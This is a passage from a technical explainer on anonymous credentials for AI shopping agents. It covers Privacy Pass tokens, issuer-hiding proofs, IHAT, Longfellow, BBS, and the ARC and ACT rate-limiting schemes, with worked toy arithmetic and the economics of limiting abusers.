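The blog post is right about the signature, because even if Apple and the issuer pooled everything they know, the token could have come from any request they had handled. But their other records could identify the user. For sites that use its services, Cloudflare both signs the tokens and receives them. It might know that it challenged a visitor to the hotel's site at 14:03:06 and received a token at 14:03:08, while Apple knows whose account requested one at 14:03:07. If few other people requested tokens in those two seconds, the companies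 could work out who visited the site by combining these records.

Davidson and colleagues accept that one organisation can play all three roles, but only if it avoids checks that identify the user, such as an account login, and users either collect tokens well before spending them or visit the site through an anonymising service. Apple's check depends on an account, so its users' privacy depends on Apple and the issuer keeping their records separate. The risk is greater in a proposed variant of Privacy Pass that gives the issuer some information about the site so that it can enforce limits. Because the attester knows who the user is and the issuer knows which site they are visiting, the two could combine their records without relying on timing.

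Mozilla concludes that Apple's design must restrict who can become an attester or an issuer. Otherwise, users would have no reason to believe that the two were independent.

### Where the tokens are in use

Privacy Pass is in everyday use, mostly between companies that have agreed in advance who issues tokens and who accepts them. According to Mozilla, Apple uses it to admit people to Private Relay and to Private Cloud Compute, its servers for AI requests, without linking what they do there to their identity. Google's Chrome uses it in a feature that hides network addresses, and the search company Kagi uses it to let subscribers search without identifying themselves. Cloudflare's Turnstile, a replacement for CAPTCHAs, treats a token as one of several signs that a visitor is genuine, according to the company's *Privacy Pass* documentation.

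Cloudflare's network handles billions of tokens a day, mainly from privacy relays such as Apple's, according to a summary of the company's *Moving past bots vs. humans*. This volume shows that issuers can sign and check tokens at the scale of the web. It is weaker evidence that tokens can control agents, because a relay mostly needs to confirm that someone is a customer, while a hotel has to limit visitors who may be trying to cheat it. Cloudflare's documentation describes the use of tokens to limit visitors' requests as still in development.

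### Tokens for an AI vendor's users

In October 2025, Cloudflare proposed using Privacy Pass to limit the users of AI agents. When the company detects an attack, it often blocks everything from the same source. Blocking a large AI vendor shuts out every honest customer along with the attacker. Web Bot Auth does not solve this, because it identifies the vendor and not the user. Cloudflare rejects extending it to individual users because it considers the risk to their privacy unacceptable.

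In the proposal, the vendor is the attester. The traveller logs in to her account with the vendor, and her agent can then obtain a fixed number of tokens from an issuer, for example 100 an hour. The agent uses one token for each request to a hotel, so making three requests to each of thirty hotels takes 90. A price-copier with one account can make only 100 requests an hour, and the hotels don't have to block the vendor's other customers.

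The hotel has to trust the vendor to count honestly. Cloudflare argues that the vendor has a reason to do so, because an issuer could stop trusting a vendor that handed out too many tokens. This threat is limited because the issuer can see how many tokens a vendor requests, but blinding hides how the vendor divides them among its users. A vendor with a million customers could give one of them 10,000 tokens without noticeably changing its total. As in PACT, the hotel can't single out a careless attester if the issuer also signs for others. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the hotel then can't rely on any of that issuer's tokens until the issuer repairs or removes the attester.

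The limit also applies when the agent collects tokens, not when it spends them. If the issuer keeps the same key for a day, an agent could save up its allowance for ten hours and then send 1,000 requests at once.

The tokens protect the traveller from the hotel more than from her vendor, because a vendor that runs the agent on its own servers can already see which sites it visits. Whether the tokens hide the vendor from the hotel depends on who signs them. If one issuer signs for six vendors, the hotel can't tell from the token which one vouched for the agent. But if each vendor signs its own tokens, the issuer's key identifies the vendor, as a Web Bot Auth signature would.

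### Three limits of one-time tokens

Cloudflare gives three reasons why tokens of this kind do not suit agents well, one of which is the data and computation needed to issue them. With 2,048-bit RSA, the agent sends 256 bytes and receives 256 bytes for each token, or about 0.5 KB in total. A thousand requests add about 500 KB of traffic, which Cloudflare calls manageable but not ideal. The issuer's work also grows with the number of tokens. If 50,000 agents each collected 1,000 tokens, signing them would take a single processor about 37 hours at the speed Cloudflare measured. VOPRF tokens require less data and computation, but the data exchanged still grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens.

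The tokens also don't give each site its own limit. Ideally, the traveller's agent could make up to 100 requests at every hotel. With 100 tokens that are valid anywhere, 60 requests at the first hotel leave only 40 for all the rest. The agent could reuse the same tokens at the next hotel, which hasn't seen them before, but the two hotels could compare nullifiers and learn that they had the same visitor. Collecting 100 tokens for each of the thirty hotels instead would take 3,000 tokens and about 1.5 MB of traffic. Neither the vendor nor the issuer could then enforce a limit of 100 per hotel from the requests alone, because blinding hides which hotel each token is for.

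The third limit, which matters most once an attack has begun, is that nobody can withdraw an individual token after the issuer has signed it. Suppose a fraudster collects 100 tokens and uses the first to test a stolen card. The hotel can refuse that request, but it cannot distinguish the other 99 tokens from those of honest guests. The vendor could close the fraudster's account to stop the supply of new tokens, but the hotel cannot tell from a token which account to report. The issuer could retire its key, but that would cancel everyone else's tokens too. Two newer kinds of credential, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) and Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), are attempts to remove these limits.

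## Hiding which organisation vouched for the agent

When a vendor signs its own customers' Privacy Pass tokens, the hotel can identify the vendor from its key. Issuer hiding avoids this by letting an agent prove that one of several accepted organisations vouched for it without revealing which one.

### Four separate secrets

When the shopping agent asks for a room in Lisbon, there are four things it might want to keep from the hotel:

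- **Which user sent it.** This is the traveller's identity.
- **Which instance it is**, meaning which running copy of the software. A hotel that recognises the copy that asked about the same two nights yesterday can raise the price without knowing whose it is.
- **Which vendor provides it.** A dishonest hotel needs this to prepare altered content for one company's agents.
- **Whether it is an agent at all**, or the traveller using her browser. Zychlinski's test site needed only this fact to serve its false page.

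An ordinary token protects the first two because it is unlinkable. It reveals the third when the vendor signs its own tokens, and probably the fourth too, since a token signed by an AI company suggests that an AI agent is presenting it.

The leak grows when a visitor holds tokens from several issuers. Mozilla warns that the set of issuers a visitor can use becomes a fingerprint, and *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) makes the same point about people who present several credentials together. A site that could learn which of twenty issuers had vouched for each visitor could sort its visitors into about a million groups.

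Whether a credential protects the fourth secret depends on who else uses the same attesters. The MoLE drafts, by engineers at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, develop the ideas behind PACT. One of them, *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), describes two arrangements. In the first, an agent presents its user's credential, which looks the same whether the person or the agent sends it. The content, timing or rate of the requests may still reveal the agent. In the second, agents have their own attesters, so that sites can tell them from people's browsers. This can still hide the vendor.

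### One issuer for many vendors

The simplest way to hide the vendor is for several vendors to have a single issuer sign all their users' tokens, which requires no new cryptography. Porcelli's scheme also relies on a shared issuer. Sharing one is easy in that scheme because everyone passes the same identity check.

One vendor might vouch only for customers with a verified payment card, while another vouches for anyone with an email address. The hotel can't tell their tokens apart, so when the second vendor's users cause trouble, it also trusts the first vendor's users less. Schlesinger and colleagues conclude that attesters with valuable endorsements have little incentive to share a reputation with attesters whose endorsements are worth less.

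The sites that rely on the issuer may not agree on how strict the checks should be either. A bank might want stricter checks than a newspaper, and the issuer would have to coordinate every change to its list of attesters with both. If the strict attesters leave to set up their own issuer, the key again reveals something about the visitor, but if everyone stays, one company controls access to many websites.

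With issuer hiding, the site groups the attesters instead. Each attester signs with its own key and on its own terms. The hotel publishes a list of the keys it accepts, and the agent proves that it holds an endorsement signed with one of them, without revealing which. The strict vendor doesn't have to agree on anything with the lax one, and each site can have a different list.

### Proving that one of three attesters vouched

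A common method is the 1-of-n OR proof, which shows that at least one of n statements is true without revealing which. *Achieving Flexible and Secure Authentication with Strong Privacy in Decentralized Networks* (2025) reviews several schemes that use it in two stages. The agent first disguises the attester's public key by raising it to a secret power. It then proves that the disguised key came from one of the keys on the list.

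Suppose the hotel accepts three attesters, whose public keys are 4, 8 and 9, and the attester with key 8 has signed the agent's endorsement. The agent chooses the secret power 5 and computes 8⁵ = 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 16 after division by 23. It then adjusts the signature so that it checks against 16 instead of 8. The number 16 doesn't show which key the agent started with, because 4² and 9³ also leave 16 after division by 23.

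The hotel can't accept just any disguised key, because a fraudster could invent a key and sign an endorsement with it. The agent therefore has to prove that it knows a power that turns one of the three listed keys into 16.

With only one key on the list, the proof would be a short exchange. The agent picks a random number, raises the key to that power and sends the result, called a commitment. The hotel replies with a random challenge. The agent multiplies the challenge by its secret power, adds its random number and sends the total as its response. The hotel then checks that

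key^response = commitment × disguised key^challenge.

An agent that doesn't know the secret power can cheat only if it knows the challenge in advance. It can then choose the response first and work backwards to a commitment that fits. Cryptographers call this simulating the proof. In an OR proof the agent simulates every branch except one, which it has to answer honestly. (Powers of these keys repeat every 11 steps, so challenges and responses are remainders after division by 11.)

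1. The agent simulates the branches for the first and third attesters. For the first, it picks the challenge 3 and the response 9, and works back to the commitment 18. For the third, it picks 6 and 2, which gives the commitment 3.
2. For the second attester, it picks the random number 7. The commitment is 8⁷, which leaves 12.
3. It hashes all three commitments together with the keys and the hotel's request for proof. The hash serves as the overall challenge, and the agent can't predict it. Suppose it is 2.
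4. The three branch challenges have to add up to the overall challenge. The agent has already used 3 and 6, so the second branch must get 4, because 3 + 4 + 6 = 13, which leaves 2.
5. The agent computes the second response from its secret power: 7 + 4 × 5 = 27, which leaves 5.

The hotel receives these numbers and checks each row:

| Attester's key | Commitment | Challenge | Response | Key^response | Commitment × 16^challenge |
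|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 3 | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| 8 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 12 |

All three rows pass, and nothing in them shows which one the agent answered honestly. The first row is exactly what an agent endorsed by the first attester would have sent if its secret power had been 2 and its random number 3. The other two rows can be explained the same way, so more computing power wouldn't help the hotel choose between them. This matters because Schlesinger and colleagues want the attester to stay hidden even from someone who records a proof today and analyses it years later with a quantum computer.

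A fraudster with no endorsement could simulate all three rows, but would have to fix the three challenges before computing the hash, so the challenges would add up to the right total only by luck. The chance is 1 in 11 here and about 1 in 2²⁵⁶ on P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. The small numbers in this example also let anyone find the secret powers by trial, which is infeasible at real sizes.

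The drawback is that the proof grows with each attester on the list. Each one adds a challenge and a response, which take 32 bytes each on P-256. The hotel can recompute the commitment from them, so it doesn't need to be sent. The proof therefore takes about 64 bytes per attester, or 384 bytes for six vendors and 64 KB for a thousand.

### IHAT: new tokens from willing attesters

*MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) proposes two ways to hide the attester, which it calls an Anchor. The July 2026 draft warns that its protocols are not final and that some may disappear.

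The first is the Issuer-Hiding Anonymous Token (IHAT), which its designers consider a placeholder name. It combines a blind signature with an OR proof. The agent obtains and spends an endorsement as follows:

1. The agent chooses a nullifier and sends the attester a blinded request. The request covers the current epoch, the period during which the endorsement will be valid.
2. The attester replies and keeps some data for a second exchange.
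3. The agent sends a second message, and the attester's answer lets it complete and check the endorsement. The attester never sees the nullifier or the finished endorsement.
4. The hotel sends the agent its list of accepted keys in a fixed order, because each row of the OR proof belongs to a position on the list.
5. The agent makes its proof. The hotel checks it, confirms that the epoch is current and looks up the nullifier to see whether anyone has already spent the endorsement. The proof works only for the request that prompted it, so a thief can't replay it elsewhere.

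IHAT runs on P-256 and avoids pairings, an operation that only special elliptic curves support efficiently. In return, the attester has to install new software and handle two exchanges per endorsement, whereas Privacy Pass needs one. The draft doesn't yet specify how the attester should match the second exchange to the first. *Round-Optimal Pairing-Free Blind Signatures* (Kastner, Tessaro and Zaverucha, 2026) presents what it describes as the first practical blind signatures that need only one exchange and no pairings, so the second exchange may be avoidable. However, these signatures are themselves zero-knowledge proofs, and a designer would still have to add issuer hiding.

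The draft gives no timings for IHAT and leaves the cryptographic details to an unfinished companion document. *Issuer-Hiding Anonymous Tokens and Credentials from Key-Randomizable Signatures* (Flamini, Friedrichs and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published work. It builds issuer-hiding tokens on the existing Tessaro–Zhu blind signature scheme and names MoLE as a use for such tokens.

### Longfellow: proofs about documents people already have

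The second way needs no new tokens. Longfellow, a zero-knowledge proof system developed at Google, lets someone prove that they hold a validly signed document without revealing the signature, the document's contents or the signer. It works with formats such as mdoc, the standard for mobile driving licences.

The agent's software runs the document through a circuit, a fixed series of calculations that succeeds only if the document is valid. Frigo (2025), one of Longfellow's designers, explained on a web standards mailing list that the circuit checks two signatures. One is the issuer's signature on the document. The other comes from a protected chip in the holder's device and covers the current session, so a copied document is useless without the device.

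Earlier that month, Frigo (2025) had described an experiment in which the circuit accepted any of 1,000 issuers' keys, with negligible increases in proving time and proof size. He also argued that hiding the issuer helps prevent tracking. A dishonest issuer could mark a person's document by choosing particular random values inside it, then ask websites to report whenever they saw the mark. A zero-knowledge proof hides those values, but the issuer could still mark people by signing their documents with different keys unless the key is hidden too.

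For the traveller, the issuer would be the state that granted her licence. The hotel would learn that she, or software acting for her, holds a licence from one of the accepted authorities. The agent's vendor wouldn't appear in the proof, because it didn't vouch for her.

Longfellow's proofs are larger and slower to make than tokens. The technical summary *Longfellow* reports that a proof about a single signature takes about 60 milliseconds and a proof about a full mdoc takes 1.17 seconds on a mobile device. Hashing the document accounts for part of the difference. In Google's benchmarks on a laptop, proving a hash took 10 milliseconds for one 64-byte block and 244 milliseconds for 33 blocks.

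| | IHAT | Longfellow |
|---|---|---|
| What the attester must change | Install new software and answer two exchanges per endorsement | Nothing, unless it wants to limit endorsements |
| Proof size | No published figure; about 64 bytes per attester if it uses the simple OR proof | About 300 KB |
| Time to make a proof | No published figure | 1.17 seconds for a full mdoc on a mobile device |
| Time to check a proof | No published figure | 0.68 seconds on a Pixel 6 Pro phone |
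| Effect of a longer list | Each attester adds a row to a simple OR proof | Negligible with 1,000 keys |

An agent would make this proof only when it first needed a credential from a site, not for every page, so a delay of a second or two may be acceptable. The proof's size is a more serious problem, because the draft puts it in a header of the web request, and many web servers by default reject headers longer than 8 or 16 KB. Checking a proof also takes time, so attackers could keep a server busy by sending it worthless ones. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest making each visitor's computer solve a puzzle first.

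Longfellow also gives the hotel less control over how many endorsements a person can get. The circuit derives the nullifier from the current epoch and a secret tied to the document, so one document yields one nullifier per epoch. But an issuer that doesn't know about MoLE has no reason to limit how many documents it hands out, and Schlesinger and colleagues warn that the number of endorsements is then unlimited. Porcelli notes that issuers may give a wallet several copies of the same credential to make its holder harder to track. If each copy contained its own secret, a person with thirty copies could get thirty endorsements.

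Porcelli also observes that the nullifier doesn't depend on the site. If the traveller's agent used the same licence at two hotels in the same epoch, both hotels would receive the same nullifier and could compare records to learn that they had the same visitor. That would expose the second secret but still protect the third. An agent using IHAT can avoid this by spending a different endorsement at each hotel.

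### Credentials built on BBS signatures

Each IHAT endorsement can be used only once, whereas academic researchers have concentrated on reusable credentials, many of which rely on BBS signatures. *Issuer Hiding for BBS-Based Anonymous Credentials* (Katz and Sefranek, 2025) describes BBS as a leading candidate for standardisation. A BBS signature covers a list of facts, such as a name, a birth date and a subscription type. The holder can prove any of them while hiding the others, as often as they like. Nobody can link these proofs to each other, but an ordinary BBS proof still reveals who issued the credential.

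Researchers have mainly tried to keep the proof from growing with the list of accepted attesters. *Achieving Flexible and Secure Authentication* credits Bobolz and colleagues with an approach in which the hotel signs the key of every attester it accepts. The agent then proves that its credential verifies under a key the hotel signed, without revealing which one. The proof stays the same size however many keys the hotel signs.

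In *Efficient Issuer-Hiding Authentication, Application to Anonymous Credential*, Sanders and Traoré made constant-size proofs more efficient for another type of signature, and Katz and Sefranek achieved issuer hiding for BBS. In both schemes, the hotel needs its own secret key to check proofs. A security company that protects thousands of websites would have to create and guard such keys, and nobody without the key could check a proof. In *Constant-Size Issuer Hiding for BBS Credentials via Randomizable Keys*, Flamini, Friedrichs and Lehmann (2026) removed this requirement, so anyone can check a proof, and kept the proof size constant. Garg, Garg and colleagues (2025) also achieved constant size, in a system where several authorities can jointly issue a credential.

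A longer list therefore does not have to mean a longer proof. Measurements of ordinary BBS proofs, which reveal the issuer, give a rough idea of how quickly an agent could make a proof that hides it. *Measuring the Performance of Candidate Verifiable Credential Schemes* found that a smartwatch needed about 1.5 seconds to present a credential with the fastest unlinkable version. Speeds often differed by a factor of ten depending on the hardware, scheme and programming language. Issuer hiding would add to these times. A rented server is much faster than a watch, though, so computing time is unlikely to stop an agent from using BBS.

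Dishonest issuers are a bigger concern. Kaaniche, Kane and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Issuer Hiding for BBS-based Anonymous Credentials*, point out that earlier security models assumed every accepted issuer was honest. They describe attacks in which a user and one corrupt issuer forge credentials with any facts they choose. The forger can pose as a customer of any accepted issuer, and the site can't find out which issuer took part. The researchers have designed and implemented a scheme that withstands such forgeries.

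A corrupt issuer can also sign false facts with its own key, which no proof about signatures can detect. Kaaniche and colleagues therefore add to each proof an encrypted copy of the issuer's key, which a designated authority can decrypt after a fraud. The hotel still can't see which issuer vouched for the visitor, but the visitor has to trust the authority not to decrypt the key without good reason.

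### The same starting allowance for everyone

With issuer hiding, every new visitor has to start with the same allowance, set at a level that is safe for the weakest attester on the list. Mozilla acknowledged this drawback for PACT.

A formula from Schlesinger and colleagues shows how much harm one weak attester can do. If an abuser holds E endorsements and can make X requests with each before the site cuts it off, the abuser gets X × E requests. Suppose the hotel is willing to lose 500 searches to any one abuser each month. While it accepts only a paid subscription that provides one endorsement a month, it can let every new visitor make 500 searches. If it then also accepts a free email service, an abuser can open enough accounts to collect 49 more endorsements. To keep the loss at 500, the hotel has to cut the starting allowance to 10 searches, even for the traveller who pays for her subscription.

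Mozilla replies that the restriction applies only at the start, because the site can raise a visitor's allowance after good behaviour. That helps a regular guest more than a traveller whose agent visits thirty hotel sites once each. A Moderator is the party that sets a site's access policy and adjusts visitors' credentials. If many of the hotels used the same Moderator, the traveller would benefit because her agent's good conduct at one site would count at the others.

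The hotel could also keep two lists, one of three strict attesters with a generous allowance and one of three lax attesters with a small allowance. The agent's choice of list would narrow its possible attesters from six to three. Each further split would let the hotel match allowances more closely to the attesters' quality, but would reveal more about who vouched for the agent. If a list has only one attester, the proof reveals who vouched, however good the cryptography is. The site decides how long its list is, and a dishonest site could pad it with attesters that vouch for nobody.

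## Limiting and withdrawing access without knowing who is visiting

A site cannot cancel an individual one-time token, and with issuer hiding the hotel doesn't know which attester to complain to either. It can still penalize abuse if a credential loses value each time its holder misbehaves and the hotel can refuse to renew it. A fraudster then loses future access without being identified, which is accountability in a weak sense. Strong accountability would also let someone find out the holder's name, as group signatures can. Weak accountability gives the hotel nobody to bill for the damage, but it limits how much damage one visitor can do.

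The idea of blocking visitors without identifying them is older than AI agents. According to Porcelli, Nymble, an earlier blacklisting system, blocked misbehaving anonymous users without learning their network addresses.

### Cloudflare's trilemma

Cloudflare describes a "rate limit trilemma", in which a system for governing access to websites can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three.

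- **Decentralised and anonymous** is the default on the web. A blocked visitor creates a new account and starts again with a clean record.
- **Decentralised and accountable** describes "log in with" buttons. The site can hold visitors to account, but they have to register and reveal their activity to a third party.
- **Anonymous and accountable** has its closest precedent in the certificate system that lets browsers check a website's identity, where rules and public logs hold websites to account. Nothing similar exists for their visitors.

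The trilemma describes existing systems, and Cloudflare does not define its three terms precisely or prove that no system can have all three properties. Whether one can depends largely on what counts as accountable. Apple's tokens already limit what an anonymous device can do, which is a mild form of accountability, though only for devices that one company approves.

Part of the trilemma rests on a proof by Douceur. As Porcelli recounts, Douceur showed that without a logically centralised authority, one party can always pose as many (a Sybil attack). Blocking visitors is therefore futile where anyone can freely create identities. The result does not rule out a system like MoLE, in which many competing attesters each certify their own users. Cloudflare, which is helping to design MoLE, calls decentralisation mandatory on the open web, so it evidently hopes to achieve all three of the trilemma's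 goals.

### ARC: up to N uses at every site

With an Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC), an agent contacts the issuer once and can then make up to N unlinkable visits to each site. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies how it works. The issuer certifies the agent's secret number without seeing it. The agent numbers its visits to each site from 0 to N − 1. For each visit, it computes a tag from its secret number, the visit number and a public text such as the site's name. The site stores the tags and rejects any repeats.

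Suppose the limit is three, the agent's secret is 3, and the first hotel's name hashes to 4. As in the OR proof, all results are remainders after division by 23. The tag is the number that gives 4 when the agent raises it to the power of its secret plus the use number. A second hotel's name hashes to 9, which produces different tags:

| Use number | Secret + use number | Tag at the first hotel | Tag at the second hotel |
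|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 18 | 16 |
| 2 | 5 | 13 | 2 |

In the first row, for example, 3³ = 27, which leaves 4, and 6³ = 216, which leaves 9.

To get a new tag for a fourth search at the first hotel, the agent would have to use the number 3, but it must attach a zero-knowledge proof that its use number lies between 0 and 2. It can therefore only repeat an old tag, which the hotel rejects. The hotel can tell from the repeated tag that two requests came from the same agent, but not whose agent it is. At realistic sizes, the tags at the two hotels look unrelated, so the hotels learn nothing by comparing them.

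One ARC credential can replace the 3,000 tokens that the traveller's agent would need for 100 requests at each of thirty hotels. The agent doesn't have to wait for one use to finish before starting the next, so it can query all thirty at once. The agent and the site agree on the limit when the agent uses the credential, so a hotel could allow 100 uses and a bank 10. If the hotel adds the date to the text that goes into the tag, the allowance resets each day.

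ARC does not let a site withdraw access. As Cloudflare points out, a malicious user can always make N requests to any site that accepts the credential. Cloudflare suggests requiring a one-time token with each use and returning a new one only if the request was acceptable. If a site refuses to return a token, the abuser loses access to every site, including those that would have accepted the request. The agent also has to wait for each reply before it visits the next site, and the site has to judge the visitor on a single request, although many attacks become visible only over several.

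### ACT: a balance the site can change but not read

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) add a balance to the credential. If the agent simply showed its balance, a site could give one visitor an unusual number and recognise it later. Schlesinger and Katz (2026), in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, therefore keep the balance hidden throughout. Each use has four steps:

1. The site states a charge.
2. The agent reveals the credential's nullifier and proves that its balance covers the charge. It also sends a locked version of the remaining balance and a new nullifier, neither of which the site can read.
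3. The site checks the proof, confirms that nobody has used the old nullifier, and records it.
4. The site signs a replacement credential for the locked balance. It can return some or all of the charge at the same time.

The site can return anything from nothing to the full amount spent, but it can't deduct more than the agent agreed to spend. A penalty therefore has to be a deposit that the site keeps. Suppose the hotel charges 3 credits for a search and takes a deposit of 5 for each attempt to pay:

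| Event | Balance before | Agent spends | Hotel returns | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hotel issues a credential | – | – | – | 10 |
| The agent searches for a room | 10 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| The agent tries to pay with a stolen card | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| The agent sends a request that matches a known attack | 2 | 1 | No replacement | None |

If the payment had been honest, the hotel would have returned all 5 credits and the balance would have stayed at 7. The agent instead has 2 credits left, too few for another search. The hotel's refusal in the last row ends the agent's access altogether, because the agent has already revealed the old nullifier and has no new credential. The hotel knows that it issued a credential worth 10 credits and later sees payments of 3, 5 and 1, but it can't tell that they came from the same visitor or what balance was left after each.

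The hotel can act on suspicion. Cloudflare suggests deducting more credit for a suspicious request than for a harmless one, so that a visitor who keeps behaving suspiciously soon runs out. But the hotel must notice the problem before it returns the replacement credential. If the owner of a stolen card complains three weeks later, the hotel can't find the fraudster's credential, because the unlinkability that protects honest guests also protects the fraudster.

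ACT also can't reward good behaviour as Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) describes, because ACT, as drafted, never returns more than the agent spent. The MoLE architecture lets a Moderator issue an additional credential instead. Schlesinger and colleagues say they have not settled how ACT's operations will fit into MoLE.

An agent can use an ACT credential for only one request at a time, because it needs a replacement credential before it can make the next request. If the connection fails after the site has recorded the nullifier, the agent could lose its remaining credits, so Schlesinger and Katz require the issuer to keep the replacement available. They also warn that an issuer could track visitors across visits by giving each one a different label, because every credential carries a label that stays the same through each replacement.

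Cloudflare proposes combining the two systems. An agent would first gain access to a site with an ARC credential limited to one use per site, and the site would then issue its own ACT credential. Each site could withdraw access without affecting the others. So far Cloudflare has published a small demonstration of ACT, in which an agent's software obtains a credential good for three requests and uses one each time it fetches a pizza menu.

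### The arithmetic behind the hidden balance

ARC and ACT both use a message authentication code (MAC), a short value computed from a message with a secret key. Checking a MAC, unlike checking a signature, requires the secret key. Ordinary MACs scramble the message too thoroughly for anyone to usefully adjust the result, but an algebraic MAC keeps enough mathematical structure for the agent to disguise it with a random number and still prove facts about what is inside.

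The same structure lets the hotel add to a balance it can't read. Suppose the agent locks a balance by computing 2^balance × 3^r, where r is a random number, and keeping the remainder after division by 23. When it tries to pay, it spends 5 of its 7 credits and locks the remaining 2 with r = 7, which gives 8. A balance of 7 locked with r = 5 also gives 8, so the hotel can't tell which balance is locked. To return the deposit, the hotel multiplies the 8 by 2⁵ and again keeps the remainder, which is 3. This is the same number the agent would get by locking a balance of 7 with r = 7. The hotel then signs it.

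The agent must also prove that it isn't overspending. An agent with 2 credits might try to spend 3 and lock a balance of −1, which in the real system would wrap around to a 76-digit balance. The agent therefore proves that its remaining balance fits into a fixed number of binary digits, such as eight for balances up to 255. It locks each digit separately and uses a two-row OR proof to show that the digit is 0 or 1. The hotel combines the locked digits, weighted by 1, 2, 4 and so on, to get the locked balance that it signs. ARC uses binary digits in a similar way to show that a use number is below the limit.

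Such proofs are called linear because they concern sums of the agent's secrets, each multiplied by a known value. They work on ordinary elliptic curves. As with VOPRF tokens, whoever checks a MAC-based credential also holds the key that creates new ones, so thirty independent hotels can't safely use the same issuer. Cloudflare notes that a credential it issued would work only at sites behind Cloudflare. Versions that anyone can check are possible, but according to slides from an IETF meeting, they need curves that support pairings. Yun and colleagues consider this a problem for adoption because less software and hardware supports those curves.

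If each vendor issued its own credentials, the issuing key would reveal the agent's vendor, as with one-time tokens. MoLE avoids this by having the Moderator both issue and check credentials. The agent shows an issuer-hiding endorsement, then receives a credential under the Moderator's key, which is the same for every vendor's agents.

### What it costs

Cloudflare measured ARC and ACT credentials good for up to 1,000 uses and compared them with one-time tokens:

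| | Blind RSA tokens | VOPRF tokens | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server time to issue 1,000 uses | 2,690 ms | 99 ms | 1.35 ms | 0.25 ms |
| Server time to check one use | 0.04 ms | 0.06 ms | 0.74 ms | 1.79 ms |
| Data the agent sends per use | 300 bytes | 96 bytes | 288 bytes | 1,867 bytes |
| Several uses at once | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Site can withdraw access | No | No | No | Yes |

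ARC and ACT move most of the work from issuing a credential to using it. Cloudflare concludes that a server does less work overall with one-time tokens than with ARC or ACT. Its figures support this for VOPRF tokens, which take about 0.16 milliseconds per use, including issuance, but not for blind RSA tokens, which take 2.73 milliseconds.

ARC's size in the table is also out of date. Cloudflare tested a version without a range proof, whereas the March 2026 draft hides the use number and proves it is within the limit. The draft's formula gives 1,647 bytes per use for a limit of 1,000. A thousand uses would send about 1.6 MB, compared with 0.8 MB for issuing and spending a thousand blind RSA tokens. Saving data is therefore no longer a good reason to choose ARC, at least for an agent that uses its whole allowance. Cloudflare says the new features matter more than the efficiency. ACT's proofs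 grow by 128 bytes each time the maximum balance doubles, so even with a limit of a million credits, a proof is only about 3 KB.

Neither system is a finished standard. The IETF's Privacy Pass working group adopted ARC on 22 October 2025, but a panel of cryptographers has to approve the draft before the group can complete its final review, according to the document history of the IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*. The March 2026 draft by Yun and colleagues has since expired. ACT was still an individual proposal in February 2026.

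### How much one abuser can take

Withdrawal limits each credential, but an abuser can start a new one with a clean record for each endorsement. The abuser can therefore make at most X × E requests, a formula from Schlesinger and colleagues in which X is the number of requests made with each credential before withdrawal and E is the number of endorsements held.

With a limit of 100 searches a day for each €5 subscription, the rival that copies 100,000 prices a day paid €5,000 a month. Now suppose each subscription brings one endorsement a month, and the hotel recognises bulk copying after 200 searches and withdraws the credential. The rival then gets only 200 searches a month from each subscription, so it needs 15,000 subscriptions to make the same three million searches, which costs €75,000 a month. If the hotel detects the copying sooner, the rival needs more subscriptions and pays more.

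The bound applies to each Moderator separately. A Moderator records the endorsements it has accepted, but it doesn't automatically have access to other Moderators' records. If thirty hotels each act as their own Moderator, a dishonest agent can use the same endorsement at all of them and make up to 30 × X × E requests. With one shared Moderator, the limit is X × E across all thirty. The hotels could also catch repeated use by comparing nullifiers. With IHAT, this would expose only cheats, because honest agents have to discard an endorsement after using it. With Longfellow, it would also link the visits of honest guests, because their documents produce the same nullifier everywhere.

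X × E is also not useful if E has no limit. Someone who steals an attester's private key can create as many endorsements as they like. Every Moderator that trusts the attester then has to accept those endorsements, and issuer hiding prevents the Moderator from seeing which attester's key leaked.

### Cheap registrations

The easiest way to raise E is to register many times with an attester that checks little. The MoLE drafts allow an attester to vouch for anyone who solves a CAPTCHA. According to Porcelli, by 2010 people were selling solved CAPTCHAs for as little as a dollar per thousand. At that price, if the hotel accepted such an attester and cut abusers off after 10 requests, a dollar would buy 10,000 requests. Improving the credential would not help much, because the weakness is in what the attester checks.

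The rud.is blog post *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) argues that such token farming moves abuse to the attesters. It predicts that the remedy will be hardware attestation, which would bring back what critics disliked about Web Environment Integrity. This danger is plausible because sites will stop trusting attesters that abusers farm, and physical devices are harder to multiply than accounts. Schlesinger and colleagues argue that adjustable limits reduce the pressure for stricter attestation, because a site that can cut visitors off quickly can tolerate less accurate attesters. But that helps only if sites can detect abuse within a few requests.

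### Resale and lending

An abuser can also obtain endorsements from people who passed the checks honestly. Porcelli's list of adversaries a system must face includes the "renter", who sells the use of their own proofs. He cites Idena, a network that tested whether its members were human, and says people there rented out their keys to "puppeteers". If 10,000 people each rent out one endorsement, an abuser can start 10,000 credentials without creating any false accounts.

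The price of renting an endorsement depends on how many each person gets. Someone who gets one a month loses their own access to a Moderator's sites by renting it out and will want payment for that, while someone who gets thirty can rent out most of them without losing access.

Designers could try to tie a credential to a key in the owner's device, so that a copy would not work on another device. Schlesinger and colleagues list this as an open problem for a simpler MoLE credential, a single Privacy Pass token that the Moderator replaces after each acceptable visit. Nothing ties the replacement to the agent that presented the old token, so one agent could earn replacements for another to use.

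Another countermeasure discourages lending by letting anyone who knows a credential's secrets harm its owner, for example by cancelling the owner's other credentials. If borrowers need those secrets to use the credential, a lender would have to trust every borrower. ACT already has a mild form of this. A borrower who has the secrets can spend zero credits and receive a replacement with the same balance and a new nullifier, which makes the lender's copy worthless.

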